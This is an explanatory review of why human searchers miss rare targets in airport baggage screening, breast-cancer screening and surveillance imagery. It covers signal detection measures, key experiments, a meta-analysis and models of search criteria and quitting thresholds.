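# Why people miss rare targets, and whether inserted synthetic targets can help: from airport screening to surveillance imagery

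## What is target prevalence, and how is a searcher's performance measured?

Visual search is the task of finding a target among things that are not targets. In some jobs, the target is rarely present. Airport screeners look at X-ray images of bags, nearly all of which are harmless. Radiologists in a breast-screening programme read mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), mostly from women without cancer. Military analysts watch video from drones that circle for hours over places where little happens. The correct answer is almost always "no", but the few images that contain a target matter far more than the rest.

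Target prevalence is the share of images that contain a target. Depending on the job, the unit may be a bag at a checkpoint, an examination in a clinic, a video clip, or a laboratory trial. Prevalence matters to psychologists because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, a pattern called the low-prevalence effect. An organisation can change the prevalence its reviewers see, sometimes unintentionally, by using a pre-filter (software that decides which images reach them) or by inserting artificial targets.

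### How rare the targets are

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis that pools the results of many earlier experiments, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) put prevalence well below 1% in both cancer screening and airport baggage checks, a description that could fit very different rates.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs the checkpoints at American airports. For 2024, TSA (2025) reported one firearm for every 135,383 travellers screened; at Minneapolis–Saint Paul the rate was about half that. Most travellers carry more than one bag, so the rate per image is lower than the rate per traveller. TSA counted 6,678 firearms in 2.1 billion carry-on bags, or about one per 314,000 bags. These rates include only the guns that screeners found, so the true prevalence of guns is higher by an unknown amount. They also leave out the many other items screeners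 look for.

Targets are much more common in breast screening. BreastScreen Norway, the national programme, invites women aged 50 to 69 for a mammogram every two years. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for 2004 to 2021. Screening found 5.9 cancers per thousand examinations, and another 1.8 per thousand were found between screening rounds, for a total of about one in 131 examinations. The rate of cancers found at screening was similar in 2024, at 6.3 per thousand, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. Both mammogram reading and airport bag screening count as low-prevalence search, but a mammogram reader in Norway meets a cancer more than two thousand times as often as an American bag screener finds a gun.

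Prevalence is much higher in laboratory experiments. The usual baseline is a target on half of all trials, and Caruso and colleagues counted anything from 1% to 30% as "low prevalence" when they chose which experiments to pool. Experimenters have little choice, because at one target in 314,000 a volunteer would almost certainly never see one.

### What an imagery analyst looks at

Military image analysis is less familiar, and its targets are harder to define. Armed forces call the work intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), which here means collecting imagery from aircraft and other sensors and having people review it. *Flexibility Versus Expertise* (Hollock, 2017), a research report by a US Air Force major, describes two different jobs done by the same group of imagery analysts. In the first, an analyst received still images one at a time from a more experienced colleague.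 The images came from high-flying aircraft such as the U-2 and the Global Hawk, and some were radar images that take special training to read. The analyst looked up the area and its history, worked out what had changed, and wrote up the findings for whoever had requested the image. In the second job, the analyst watched near-live video from a Predator or Reaper drone. Some days that meant helping troops under fire, or warning a pilot about civilians before a strike. On a "pattern of life" mission, which aims to learn the normal routine of a place, the aircraft could circle over one area for an entire shift without the analyst seeing any significant activity.

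Air Force drones collected more than 30,000 hours of video a month, by Hollock's figure, the equivalent of about 41 cameras running day and night. Hollock also mentions software that would point analysts to the parts worth watching, so that they would not have to watch thousands of hours in which nothing happens.

There seems to be no public count for this work comparable to TSA's, and making one would be difficult for two reasons. First, continuous video has no natural unit to count. Suppose that in an eight-hour shift a truck stops at a house for one minute. If the shift is cut into one-minute clips, prevalence is one in 480, or 0.2%; with hour-long clips it is one in eight. A prevalence figure for video therefore means little without the clip length. Second, the target is harder to define. Whether a bag contains a gun is a matter of fact, but an analyst on a pattern-of-life mission is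 looking for a departure from routine, and two competent analysts might disagree about whether the truck was one.

### Four outcomes, and why accuracy misleads

When a searcher answers yes or no to each image, there are four possible results. If the image contains a target, "yes" is a hit and "no" is a miss. If it doesn't, "yes" is a false alarm and "no" is a correct rejection. The Norwegian data are unusual because they provide real counts for all four results. Here "yes" means the programme called the woman back for further tests. Hovda and colleagues report the hits and misses, and the false alarms and correct rejections follow by subtraction from their totals of 32,840 recalls and 1,017,208 examinations.

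| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Programme answered "yes" | 5,977 hits | 26,863 false alarms |
| Programme answered "no" | 1,812 misses | 982,556 correct rejections |

The hit rate is the share of target-present images in which the searcher reports the target, here 5,977 of 7,789, or 76.7%. The miss rate is the other 23.3%. The false alarm rate is the share of target-absent images in which the searcher reports a target, here 26,863 of 1,009,419, or 2.7%.

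Some care is needed in reading these numbers. They describe a programme and not a person. Two radiologists read every examination independently, and if either had any suspicion the case went to a meeting, which decided on the recall. About 8.9% of examinations reached that meeting and 3.2% ended in a recall, so individual readers said "maybe" far more often than the programme said "yes". The misses are also a mixed group. They are cancers that doctors diagnosed within two years of a screening examination that had not found them, and some of them were probably invisible, or not yet there, on the day. (A few of these women had in fact come back for tests, which wrongly cleared them. Moving them to another cell would hardly change the rates.)

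Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that were right, is a misleading summary of such a table when targets are rare. The Norwegian programme's accuracy was 97.2%, but a programme that never recalled anyone would have scored 99.2%, the share of examinations without cancer, while finding no cancers. The lower the prevalence, the more overall accuracy depends on how rarely the searcher raises a false alarm.

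Low prevalence also means that most alarms are false, as searchers quickly learn. Only 18% of the women whom the programme called back had cancer, because a false alarm rate of 2.7% across a million healthy examinations produces about 27,000 false alarms. At the same false alarm rate, screeners at a checkpoint where one bag in 314,000 held a gun would stop more than 8,000 harmless bags for each one that held a gun.

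### Sensitivity and criterion

Hit rate and false alarm rate have to be read together, because a searcher can raise both by saying "yes" more readily, without getting any better at seeing targets. Signal detection theory is the standard way to separate a searcher's ability to see targets from their readiness to say "yes".

The theory assumes that every image gives the observer some amount of evidence for a target. The amounts from images without a target follow a bell curve, and the amounts from images with a target follow a second bell curve of the same width, shifted to the right. The observer sets a cutoff and says "yes" to any image with more evidence than that. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the peaks.

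Nobody can observe the curves directly, but the two rates are enough to recover both quantities. Write H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate, and let z be the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. If the no-target curve has its peak at zero and the cutoff is at k, then z(F) = −k and z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting one from the other removes k. Averaging them and changing the sign gives k − d′/2, the distance of the cutoff from the midpoint. Hence:

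d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

For the Norwegian programme, z(0.767) is 0.73 and z(0.0266) is −1.93, so d′ = 0.73 + 1.93 = 2.66 and c = −½(0.73 − 1.93) = 0.60. An observer with a d′ of zero could not tell targets from non-targets. A c of zero means no bias towards either answer, and a positive c, as here, means that the observer demands more evidence before answering "yes" and so leans towards "no".

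The separate screening centres in the same data show what the distinction is good for. Of the ten centres that Hovda and colleagues list, number 4 recalled the smallest share of women (1.9%) and number 8 the largest (4.2%). Working back from the published counts and percentages gives roughly these scores:

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Overall accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | 76.7% | 2.7% | 97.2% | 2.7 | 0.60 |
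| Centre 4 | 70.5% | 1.4% | 98.4% | 2.7 | 0.83 |
| Centre 8 | 79.1% | 3.6% | 96.3% | 2.6 | 0.50 |

By d′, the two centres were about equally good at telling cancer from healthy tissue. They differed mostly in their cutoff for recall. Centre 4 was more reluctant to recall and missed a larger share of the cancers, yet its overall accuracy was higher. The centres screened different women, partly on different machines, so we can infer little from the comparison about why they differed. It does show that a hit rate can change by nearly nine points while d′ hardly changes.

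These measures have two weaknesses when targets are rare. The first is that the formulas assume both bell curves have the same width. If the curve for targets is wider, d′ will appear to change when an observer changes only the cutoff, so a change in reluctance to report targets can look like a loss of skill. The second weakness is a shortage of data. A thousand trials at 1% prevalence contain ten targets, so one extra miss lowers the hit rate by ten percentage points, and an observer who finds all ten has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite. The shortage is much worse at a checkpoint, where a screener who looked at 1,000 bags a day would detect a gun about once in 314 working days, and the misses would leave no record. This is one reason airports use threat image projection, which inserts fictitious threats into the X-ray images of real bags and records what the screener does.

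### Before 2005

The idea of inserting false targets is older than the X-ray checkpoint. It came out of research on vigilance, the ability to stay ready for small, infrequent signals over a long period. Psychologists took up the subject because of radar operators on long watches. OGHFA's *Attention and Vigilance*, a briefing note on human factors in aviation, describes the best-known experiment, which Norman Mackworth published in 1950. People watched a clock whose needle moved in single jumps and had to report the occasional double jump. In tasks of this kind, observers typically detect fewer signals as the watch goes on, with most of the decline in the first half hour.

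Vigilance researchers also use rare signals, but they study how performance changes over time, whereas prevalence researchers study how it changes as targets become less common. Performance can decline at low prevalence even if the searcher isn't tired. The two topics were connected early on. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory published a paper that treated vigilance as a statistical decision, the approach behind d′ and c. In some later vigilance experiments, observers became more willing to report a signal when signals grew more frequent during a session. If frequency has that effect, adding signals is an obvious remedy. Broadbent remarked in 1964 that people had often proposed mixing artificial signals with real ones to make radar monitors and industrial inspectors more efficient.

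Radiologists encountered the problem when testing how well doctors read images. A test needs enough diseased cases to score, so its prevalence is usually far higher than the clinic's. Harold Kundel asked whether test results would hold in the clinic. According to Caruso and colleagues, his work suggested that low prevalence could systematically bias radiologists' decisions and make their measured performance harder to interpret. Later laboratory studies had conflicting results. In one, 14 readers looked at chest images at five levels of prevalence, and the study found no detectable difference in the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, according to the reanalysis in *The Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*.

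That null result is weaker than it may look, because the area under the curve would have stayed the same even if readers had become much more reluctant to say "yes" at low prevalence. The curve plots hit rate against false alarm rate for every possible cutoff, so the area beneath it measures how well a reader separates diseased from healthy cases, wherever the cutoff lies. The reanalysis therefore used the readers' confidence ratings. In 2005, cognitive psychologists tested the question with simulated baggage and counted the misses directly.

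## How much more often are rare targets missed?

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) gave volunteers a simplified version of a bag screener's job. The volunteers saw a jumble of semi-transparent objects on a noisy background and had to say whether any of the objects was a tool. Twelve people each worked through 200 trials with a tool on half of them, 200 with a tool on 10%, and 2,000 with a tool on 1%. They received feedback and points, and each picture stayed on the screen until they answered. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that in the older vigilance experiments, the signals soon disappeared.

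The volunteers missed 7% of the tools at 50% prevalence and 30% at 1% prevalence. Each person's 2,000 low-prevalence trials included only 20 tools, but the whole group's included 240, of which they missed about 72. With 240 targets, chance alone might shift the miss rate by about six percentage points either way, far less than the 23-point gap.

The volunteers also gave up quickly. People normally take longer to answer "no" than "yes", because they can stop as soon as they find a target but have to look through everything to be sure there isn't one. Wolfe and colleagues found that when tools were rare, the volunteers stopped searching in less time than they needed, on average, to find a tool.

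The 1% block was ten times as long as the others, so tiredness or boredom might have caused some of the misses. Another experiment in the same paper makes that unlikely as the main explanation. It mixed targets of different frequencies in the same run, so that observers were equally tired for all of them. They missed 11% of the targets that appeared on 44% of trials, 25% of those that appeared on 10%, and 52% of those that appeared on 1%. About half of the trials held a target of some kind, so these observers weren't saying "no" all day either. (In a longer run of 4,000 trials at 1% prevalence, observers missed 41% of targets, against 11% in an opening 100 trials at 34%. That comparison does mix rarity with tiredness.)

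Later laboratory studies often report similar figures. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of 40% or more among untrained observers at a prevalence of 10% or below.

### Rare items in a phone game

Bag screeners look for many kinds of target at once, some much rarer than others. Studying the rarest kinds takes many trials. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs, psychologists at Duke University, got enough trials from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search simulated X-rays of carry-on bags. Their paper, *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (2013), relates how often items appeared to how often players found them.

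Medical Xpress' *Screeners miss the really rare stuff* (2013), the university's account of the work, reports 20 million searches played between December 2012 and March 2013, with 78 prohibited items ranging from oversized bottles to dynamite. (The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* gives about 200 million trials, but either number is ample.) Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Thirty of the 78 items appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found only 27% of those.

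Mitroff and Biggs fitted a logarithmic curve to the relation between frequency and detection. On such a curve, the detection rate falls by the same number of percentage points each time an item becomes ten times rarer. A drop in frequency from 1% to 0.1% therefore lowers detection as much as a drop from 10% to 1%, even though 0.9 percentage points is a much smaller change than 9. The curve fitted well, with frequency accounting for about 92% of the variation in detection (adjusted R² = 0.92).

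The game doesn't measure the low-prevalence effect quite as Wolfe and colleagues first did, because half of the searches contained a prohibited item. Targets as a whole were therefore common and only particular items were rare, as in the mixed-target experiment. Mitroff took this as evidence that players had adjusted their search to the items that turned up often, and were not simply losing vigilance or falling out of the habit of responding.

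Some of the 73% miss rate for the rarest items could be due to unfamiliarity, though. Nobody assigned frequencies to items at random, and a player who has met an item only twice may not know what it looks like in an X-ray. Unfamiliarity can't fully explain why people miss rare things, since the volunteers who missed 30% of the tools in 2005 presumably knew what a tool looks like. But unfamiliarity and low expectation go together in real jobs too, and the game's data can't show how much each contributes.

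Rare kinds of target also matter in medicine. A mammogram can show cancer in several ways, and some of the signs are much rarer than cancer itself. Mitroff and Biggs give the example of architectural distortion, in which the breast tissue looks pulled out of shape. It appears in fewer than 0.05% of cases. Even the game's ultra-rare items were much more common than some real threats. An item that appears in 0.15% of bags, or one in 667, turns up about 470 times as often as American screeners find a gun.

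### Radiologists in the clinic and in the laboratory

Volunteers and game players have little at stake. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether experts miss more cancers because cancer is rare. The researchers added 100 old mammograms to the daily work of a hospital's breast-screening service. Fifty showed a cancer that a biopsy confirmed at the time or later. The other 50 were normal and came from women who stayed free of cancer for at least two years afterwards. The researchers gave each case a fictitious name and history and added the cases over nine months, slowly enough that cancer prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported noticing that an inserted case was out of place.

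Nine months after the last insertion, six of the 14 read all 100 cases, half of which had cancer, in a laboratory session of about three hours. The table gives the two error rates and the d′ and c calculated from them.

| | Clinic, about 1% prevalence | Laboratory, 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal cases called abnormal | 20% | 27% |
| d′ | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| c | 0.16 | −0.28 |

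Each inserted case went to one radiologist in the clinic, so the 30% miss rate is 15 cancers out of 50. At least one of the six laboratory readers found each of the 15 missed cancers, and all six found seven of them, so the cancers were detectable. The rise in misses was statistically significant, but the fall in false alarms was not. With so few cases, chance could also easily produce the difference in d′, but the change in c is harder to attribute to chance.

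The 30% should not be read as the hospital's normal miss rate, because some of the 50 cases were harder than average. They came from a screening round before the one that found the cancer, when a radiologist had read the mammogram as normal and the cancer was visible only in hindsight. The more important result is the difference between the two settings, since both used the same cases.

But the settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this and say it was unavoidable, because doctors would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer, and a laboratory test at 1% would require them to read thousands of normal cases. They argue that motivation can't explain the result, because radiologists should try harder when they think the patients are real. That argument addresses carelessness, but not the different consequences of a false alarm. Calling a normal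 case abnormal brings a healthy woman back for tests in the clinic but has no consequences in the laboratory, so radiologists have reason to say "yes" more freely in the laboratory whatever the prevalence. Some of the gap between 12% and 30% may come from this. The study is good evidence that experts miss cancers in ordinary work that they would report in a test, but weaker evidence that prevalence causes all of the difference.

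### Did the observers see the target after all?

Soon after the first experiment, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) raised the best-known objection in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. They suggested that many observers had seen the rare target but realised it a moment too late, because after a long run of "no" answers people press "no" before they have finished processing the image.

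To test this, they gave 20 young adults a search for tools among photographs of toys, clothes, birds and food. Each display held between three and 18 non-overlapping objects on a plain white background. There were 200 trials at 50% prevalence, 200 at 10% and 1,000 at 2%. The experimenters told everyone which prevalence was coming and gave no feedback. Half of the participants had an extra key that they could press during the next trial to reverse their last answer if they realised it was wrong.

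| Prevalence | Missed, no correction key | Missed, with key, before corrections | Missed, with key, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

The ten people with the key were shown a total of 200 targets in the 2% block. They missed about 54 at first, then corrected about 34 of those. Of all their corrections, 94.4% changed a wrong "no" to a "yes". The people without a key also seem to have known about their misses at least some of the time. They answered 231 milliseconds faster in the run-up to a miss than in the run-up to a hit, then slowed down by 161 milliseconds on the trial after a miss, although nobody had told them of the mistake.

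Fleck and Mitroff's data clearly show that letting people correct themselves shrinks the effect of prevalence on the error rate, but they don't establish the paper's conclusion that it removes the effect. The test comparing the two groups was significant, so the correction key did help. But the miss rate after corrections still rose from 4% to 10% when targets were rare, and with ten people in the group, a non-significant result is weak evidence that no effect was left.

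Fleck and Mitroff's results also show a limit of the criterion, c, as a measure. For the group without a key, the miss and false alarm rates give a d′ of 3.7 at all three levels of prevalence, while c climbs from 0.6 to 1.0 to 1.4. (The match in d′ is partly luck, because each block produced only about four to seven false alarms.) The rise in c could mean that people wanted more evidence before saying "yes" or that they pressed "no" too soon. Both produce the same numbers, because the formula uses only the answers people gave. So a change in c can't show whether Fleck and Mitroff were right.

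Other researchers tested the correction key on different kinds of search. Anina Rich and colleagues reported in 2008 that the results depended on the task, and Michael Van Wert and colleagues replied in 2009 with a study of simulated bags. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) reviews this work in its introduction. Hasty key presses accounted for the extra misses in easy searches, such as those where a simple feature like colour or orientation distinguishes the target, or where there are few objects to check. In harder searches, the effect persisted even when observers could correct their last answer or had to confirm it before moving on. When experimenters forced people to slow down and also let them correct mistakes, the chance to correct reduced the effect of prevalence without eliminating it.

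This makes sense, because people can correct a miss only if they notice the target. Fleck and Mitroff's displays showed a few separate objects on a white background, so someone could take in the picture at a glance and realise a moment later that one object was a hammer. In an X-ray image, objects overlap and show through one another, so the searcher may never pick out the gun, and then a correction key doesn't help. Real bags are closer to these harder displays.

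Two of the findings above are also hard to explain by hasty responses. In the phone game, half of the bags held a prohibited item, so players were not answering "no" over and over, yet they still missed most of the rarest items. The other finding is the mammography result. Fleck and Mitroff (who also co-wrote the phone game paper) noted that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray image and see fewer than 100 a day, and inferred that haste was unlikely to explain misses in radiology. They cited the early laboratory study that had found no effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy. Six years later, Evans and colleagues found a large difference between clinic and laboratory. Even if the difference in consequences explains part of that gap, premature key presses probably don't explain the rest.

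Fleck and Mitroff recommended that anyone who searches quickly for rare targets should be able to go back at once, for example by reversing the conveyor belt at an airport. This advice still holds, because a screener who inspects a bag in three to five seconds will sometimes notice a weapon just after letting it through.

### The pooled evidence

In their July 2026 meta-analysis, Caruso and colleagues used 62 comparisons from 29 publications to calculate how much the criterion and sensitivity differed between low prevalence and medium prevalence (40% to 60%).

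They express each difference as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (how much individual observers vary), with a small correction for sample size. This puts experiments with different tasks on one scale. They subtracted the low-prevalence average from the medium-prevalence average, so a negative g for the criterion means observers were more reluctant to say "yes" when targets were rare.

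| | Average g | 95% confidence interval | Range expected for a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | −1.80 | −2.14 to −1.46 | −3.50 to −0.10 |
| Sensitivity | 0.13 | −0.11 to 0.37 | −0.66 to 0.92 |

A g of −1.80 is very large. If observers' criteria follow a bell curve, about 96% of people at low prevalence are more reluctant to say "yes" than the average person at medium prevalence. The difference in sensitivity is small, and its confidence interval includes zero. On average, people searching for rare targets answer as if they need more evidence to say "yes", but there is no clear sign that they become worse at telling targets from other things.

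The pooled g of −1.80 measures the shift in c in standard deviations between people, so the change in c itself depends on how much people vary. An observer with a d′ of 2.5 and no bias misses 11% of targets. If the standard deviation of c between people is 0.3, a g of −1.80 raises this observer's c by 0.54 and the miss rate to 24%. If it is 0.5, c rises by 0.90 and the miss rate to 36%. The pooled result therefore shows that the shift is large compared with the differences between people, but it does not give a miss rate for any particular job.

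The intervals in the last column of the table are wider than the confidence intervals because the true effect varies between experiments. A new experiment might show a criterion shift close to zero or one nearly twice the average. It might also show a moderate rise or fall in sensitivity, so an average change near zero doesn't rule out a loss in some tasks.

Caruso and colleagues found no detectable difference in how strongly low prevalence affects novices and professionals (radiologists and airport security officers). This fits the mammography study and a separate experiment in which newly trained American screeners also missed more targets at low prevalence. The two groups may still differ, but the finding counts against the hope that training and experience make people immune.

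The figure of −1.80 probably overstates the typical effect. The larger and more precise experiments found the smallest shifts, as would be expected if small studies with unimpressive results tend to stay unpublished. Egger's test, a standard check for this pattern, was significant for the criterion (p = 0.013) but not for sensitivity. Caruso and colleagues think that real differences between experiments are the likelier cause, and argue that missing studies could hardly reverse so large an effect. They are probably right about the direction of the effect, but its size is less certain, particularly since laboratories often tell people after every trial whether they were right. This feedback seems to enlarge the effect, and few real jobs can provide it.

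Missing data are another problem, because fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met the criteria for inclusion came with enough information to use. Also, when the same people had searched at both levels of prevalence and a paper didn't report how closely their two scores were related, the authors treated the scores as if they came from different people. That tends to make g too small, whereas publication bias tends to make it too large.

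The most serious limitation for airports and clinics is the range of prevalence. Most of the low-prevalence conditions were between 2% and 5%, and the inclusion rules excluded anything below 1%. Estimating the effect at real rates therefore requires extrapolation, and the result depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Caruso and colleagues found a roughly linear relation within their range, with each extra percentage point between the two conditions adding about 0.05 to the size of the criterion shift. If the same relation held below 1%, going from 1% to one bag in 314,000 would make almost no further difference, because the change is less than one percentage point.

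The logarithmic curve from the phone game implies something much worse. On that curve, the drop in detection depends on how many times rarer the target becomes. Going from 50% to 1% makes it 50 times rarer, while going from 1% to one in 314,000 makes it about 3,000 times rarer, which is roughly twice as far on a logarithmic scale. The curve has to flatten somewhere, because the detection rate can't fall below zero and players already found only 27% of the rarest items. The curve also comes from a game in which half the bags held a target, whereas a checkpoint screener can go for months without seeing a gun.

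## What changes in the searcher when targets become rare?

Some of the reluctance to say "yes" that Caruso and colleagues found is sensible. If nearly every bag is harmless, a faint suspicion about any one bag is probably wrong. So it helps to work out how reluctant an ideal observer would be before looking for a fault in the searcher.

### How reluctant should an observer be?

Take an observer who wants to make as few errors as possible and regards a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Write p for the prevalence and x for the evidence in an image, counted from the midpoint between the two bell curves. The no-target curve then peaks at −d′/2 and the target curve at +d′/2. At evidence x, the height of the target curve divided by the height of the no-target curve is

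e^(−(x − d′/2)²/2) / e^(−(x + d′/2)²/2) = e^(d′x)

This ratio is the number of times likelier the evidence is if the image contains a target than if it doesn't. Before the observer looks, the odds against a target are (1 − p)/p, which is 1 at 50% prevalence and 49 at 2%. "Yes" is the better bet when the evidence outweighs those odds, that is, when e^(d′x) is greater than (1 − p)/p. Taking logarithms gives the best place for the cutoff:

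c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

The table applies the formula to an observer with a d′ of 2.5. The last row uses the rate at which American screeners find guns.

| Prevalence | Best c | Targets missed | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 11% | 11% |
| 10% | 0.88 | 36% | 1.7% |
| 2% | 1.56 | 62% | 0.25% |
| One in 314,000 | 5.06 | over 99.9% | practically zero |

At 2% prevalence, this observer misses most targets but still makes the fewest errors possible. Of 1,000 images, 20 contain a target. The observer misses about 12 of them and raises two or three false alarms, for about 15 errors in all. With a neutral criterion, the same observer would miss only two targets but raise about 104 false alarms. Someone who answered "no" to every image would make 20 errors.

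Few people would want a bag screener to work like this, because a missed weapon is much worse than an unnecessary bag search. Write M for the cost of a miss and F for the cost of a false alarm. The observer should now say "yes" when the expected cost of a wrong "no" is higher than that of a wrong "yes", and the best cutoff becomes

c = ln[(1 − p)/p × F/M] / d′

If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, that exactly offsets the 49-to-1 odds against a target at 2% prevalence, and the best criterion is neutral again. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, the neutral observer's errors on those 1,000 images add up to about 207 units, compared with about 610 for the observer who aimed to be right as often as possible.

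Carelessness is a poor description of what happens when targets become rare, if searchers are judged against an ideal observer. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers without a correction key had a d′ of about 3.7. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best criterion at that d′ is 0 at 50% prevalence and 1.05 at 2%. The volunteers' actual criterion went from 0.6 to 1.4, so they were too reluctant to report a target at both prevalences, but they shifted slightly less than the ideal observer would. The low-prevalence effect is a problem because searchers set their criterion by how likely a target is, when the job requires them to also consider the consequences of each kind of error.

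The size of the mismatch depends on how bad a miss is, and the formula can also be used to calculate how bad a miss would have to be for a given criterion to be the best one. At 1% prevalence and a d′ of 1.4, the c of 0.16 that Evans and colleagues' radiologists had in the clinic is best if a missed cancer is about 80 times as bad as a false alarm. An observer with the same d′ who only minimised errors would have missed more than 99% of the cancers, so the radiologists were clearly taking the stakes into account. Whether 80 is enough depends on the value of finding a cancer early and the harm of recalling a healthy woman, which search experiments can't determine.

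The same reasoning applies to how long to search. Suppose another second of looking has a 10% chance of revealing a target if there is one. At the start of a search, that second reveals a target in about one in 20 images at 50% prevalence and one in 500 at 2%. A searcher in a hurry has good reason to stop sooner when targets are rare.

### Two thresholds

The formula treats an image as a single piece of evidence, but a real searcher looks at one thing after another and has to decide when to stop. Jeremy Wolfe and Michael Van Wert therefore proposed that prevalence affects two separate decisions, which Wolfe phrased as "Is it a target?" and "Should I quit?" in the Association for Psychological Science's *Visual Search Gets Real*.

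On this account, attention settles on an item, such as a dark shape in a bag, and the searcher compares the evidence that it is a target with a criterion. If the evidence meets the criterion, the searcher answers "yes" and the search ends. If not, attention moves to another item. The searcher answers "no" if the time spent, or the number of items inspected, reaches a quitting threshold before any item has been accepted. When targets become rare, the criterion for each item rises and the quitting threshold falls, and each change leads to more misses.

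Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, tested the idea with simulated baggage. Scientific American's *Tumors and concealed weapons beware* puts the number of participants at two dozen. In one experiment, 98% of the bags contained a weapon. The frequent "yes" answers were no quicker than usual, which suggests that people don't simply become fast and sloppy with whichever answer they give most often. The rare "no" answers became much slower because people who expected a target searched longer before giving up. False alarms also rose, as people accepted more harmless objects as weapons.

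In the other experiment, prevalence rose and fell in a smooth wave over 1,000 trials. The criterion and the time people took to say "no" followed the wave, but sensitivity and the time they took to say "yes" did not. A single criterion for the whole image does not easily explain this pattern, because it should affect the speed of both answers. A quitting threshold affects only searches in which people find nothing.

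Some of the false alarms at 98% prevalence may have been guesses. A person who has found nothing may still say "yes" because nearly every bag so far has held a weapon. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* describes such answers as prevalence-based decisions, as distinct from decisions based on what the person found. Wolfe and Van Wert's model does not allow for them, since in it a person who finds nothing always says "no". If some of the rise in false alarms came from guessing, it is weaker evidence that people judged each item more leniently.

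*Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* provides more direct evidence that the quitting threshold can move. In its experiments, researchers used an eye tracker to add a target to a display while the person was already searching it, which let them control how soon the target could be found. When targets appeared after two seconds, people gave up on displays without a target more than three seconds sooner than in a control experiment without this manipulation, a 25% reduction. They also looked at fewer items than people whose targets appeared after four seconds. Searchers evidently learn how long a successful search takes and stop soon after that. In a job with several kinds of target, people who quickly find the easy, common kind may therefore learn to stop before they reach a rare, well-hidden one.

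The two thresholds also help explain why, in the pooled evidence, d′ hardly changes on average when targets become rare. Quitting early ought to lower d′, because nobody can tell a target from a harmless object without inspecting it. An invented example shows how d′ can nevertheless stay about the same. Each image has 20 items, and at most one is a target. With an ordinary criterion, the searcher accepts as targets 90% of the targets and 0.5% of the harmless items they inspect. The strict criterion is one standard deviation higher. "Half inspected" means ten items picked at random.

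| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ for the image | c for the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inspected, ordinary criterion | 91% | 9.5% | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Half inspected, ordinary criterion | 48% | 4.9% | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| All inspected, strict criterion | 61% | 0.35% | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Half inspected, strict criterion | 31% | 0.17% | 2.4 | 1.7 |

A stable d′ doesn't prove that people searched the whole image. Quitting halfway lowers d′ by a full point, but a stricter criterion raises it, because any of the 20 items in an image could cause a false alarm and a stricter criterion prevents nearly all of these. When searchers both quit early and become stricter, d′ ends up close to where it started, while the hit rate falls from 91% to 31%.

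### Never looked at, or looked at and rejected?

Eye movements can distinguish the two thresholds, which yes-or-no answers can't. A miss is a search error (called a selection error in some papers) if the searcher never looked at the target, and an identification error if the searcher looked straight at it and still answered "no". A low quitting threshold leads to search errors, and a strict criterion for each item leads to identification errors.

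Peltier and Becker (2016) tracked people's eyes during searches at high, medium and low prevalence. At 10% prevalence, 76% of the misses were search errors, meaning that the person never looked at the target. If people missed 40% of the targets, a typical rate for untrained observers at this prevalence, they would have failed to look at about 30% of all targets and rejected about one in seven of those they did look at.

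The 76% describes the misses at one level of prevalence, which doesn't mean that early quitting causes 76% of the low-prevalence effect. People make search errors when targets are common too. The effect depends on how each kind of error changes with prevalence, and Peltier and Becker found that identification errors became more frequent as prevalence fell. Before that, there was good evidence that the quitting threshold moves, but little that people judge each item more strictly.

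As targets became rarer, people also looked longer at the targets and more briefly at the harmless items. Signal detection theory doesn't model timing, so Peltier and Becker used a drift diffusion model, in which evidence about an item builds up noisily until it reaches one of two boundaries, "target" or "not a target". If low prevalence moves the "target" boundary further away and the other one closer, people will dismiss harmless items quickly and need longer to accept a real target. Identification errors occur when the evidence about a real target reaches the "not a target" boundary first. Version 6.0 of Guided Search, Wolfe's (2021) computer model of visual search, identifies each item by diffusion, which takes more than 150 milliseconds, and ends an unsuccessful search when a growing quitting signal reaches an adjustable threshold.

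Peltier and Becker repeated the experiment with items that appeared rapidly one after another. The display set the pace, so searchers couldn't leave part of an image unsearched by quitting early. The results were the same, which supports the idea that the stricter criterion causes misses independently of early quitting.

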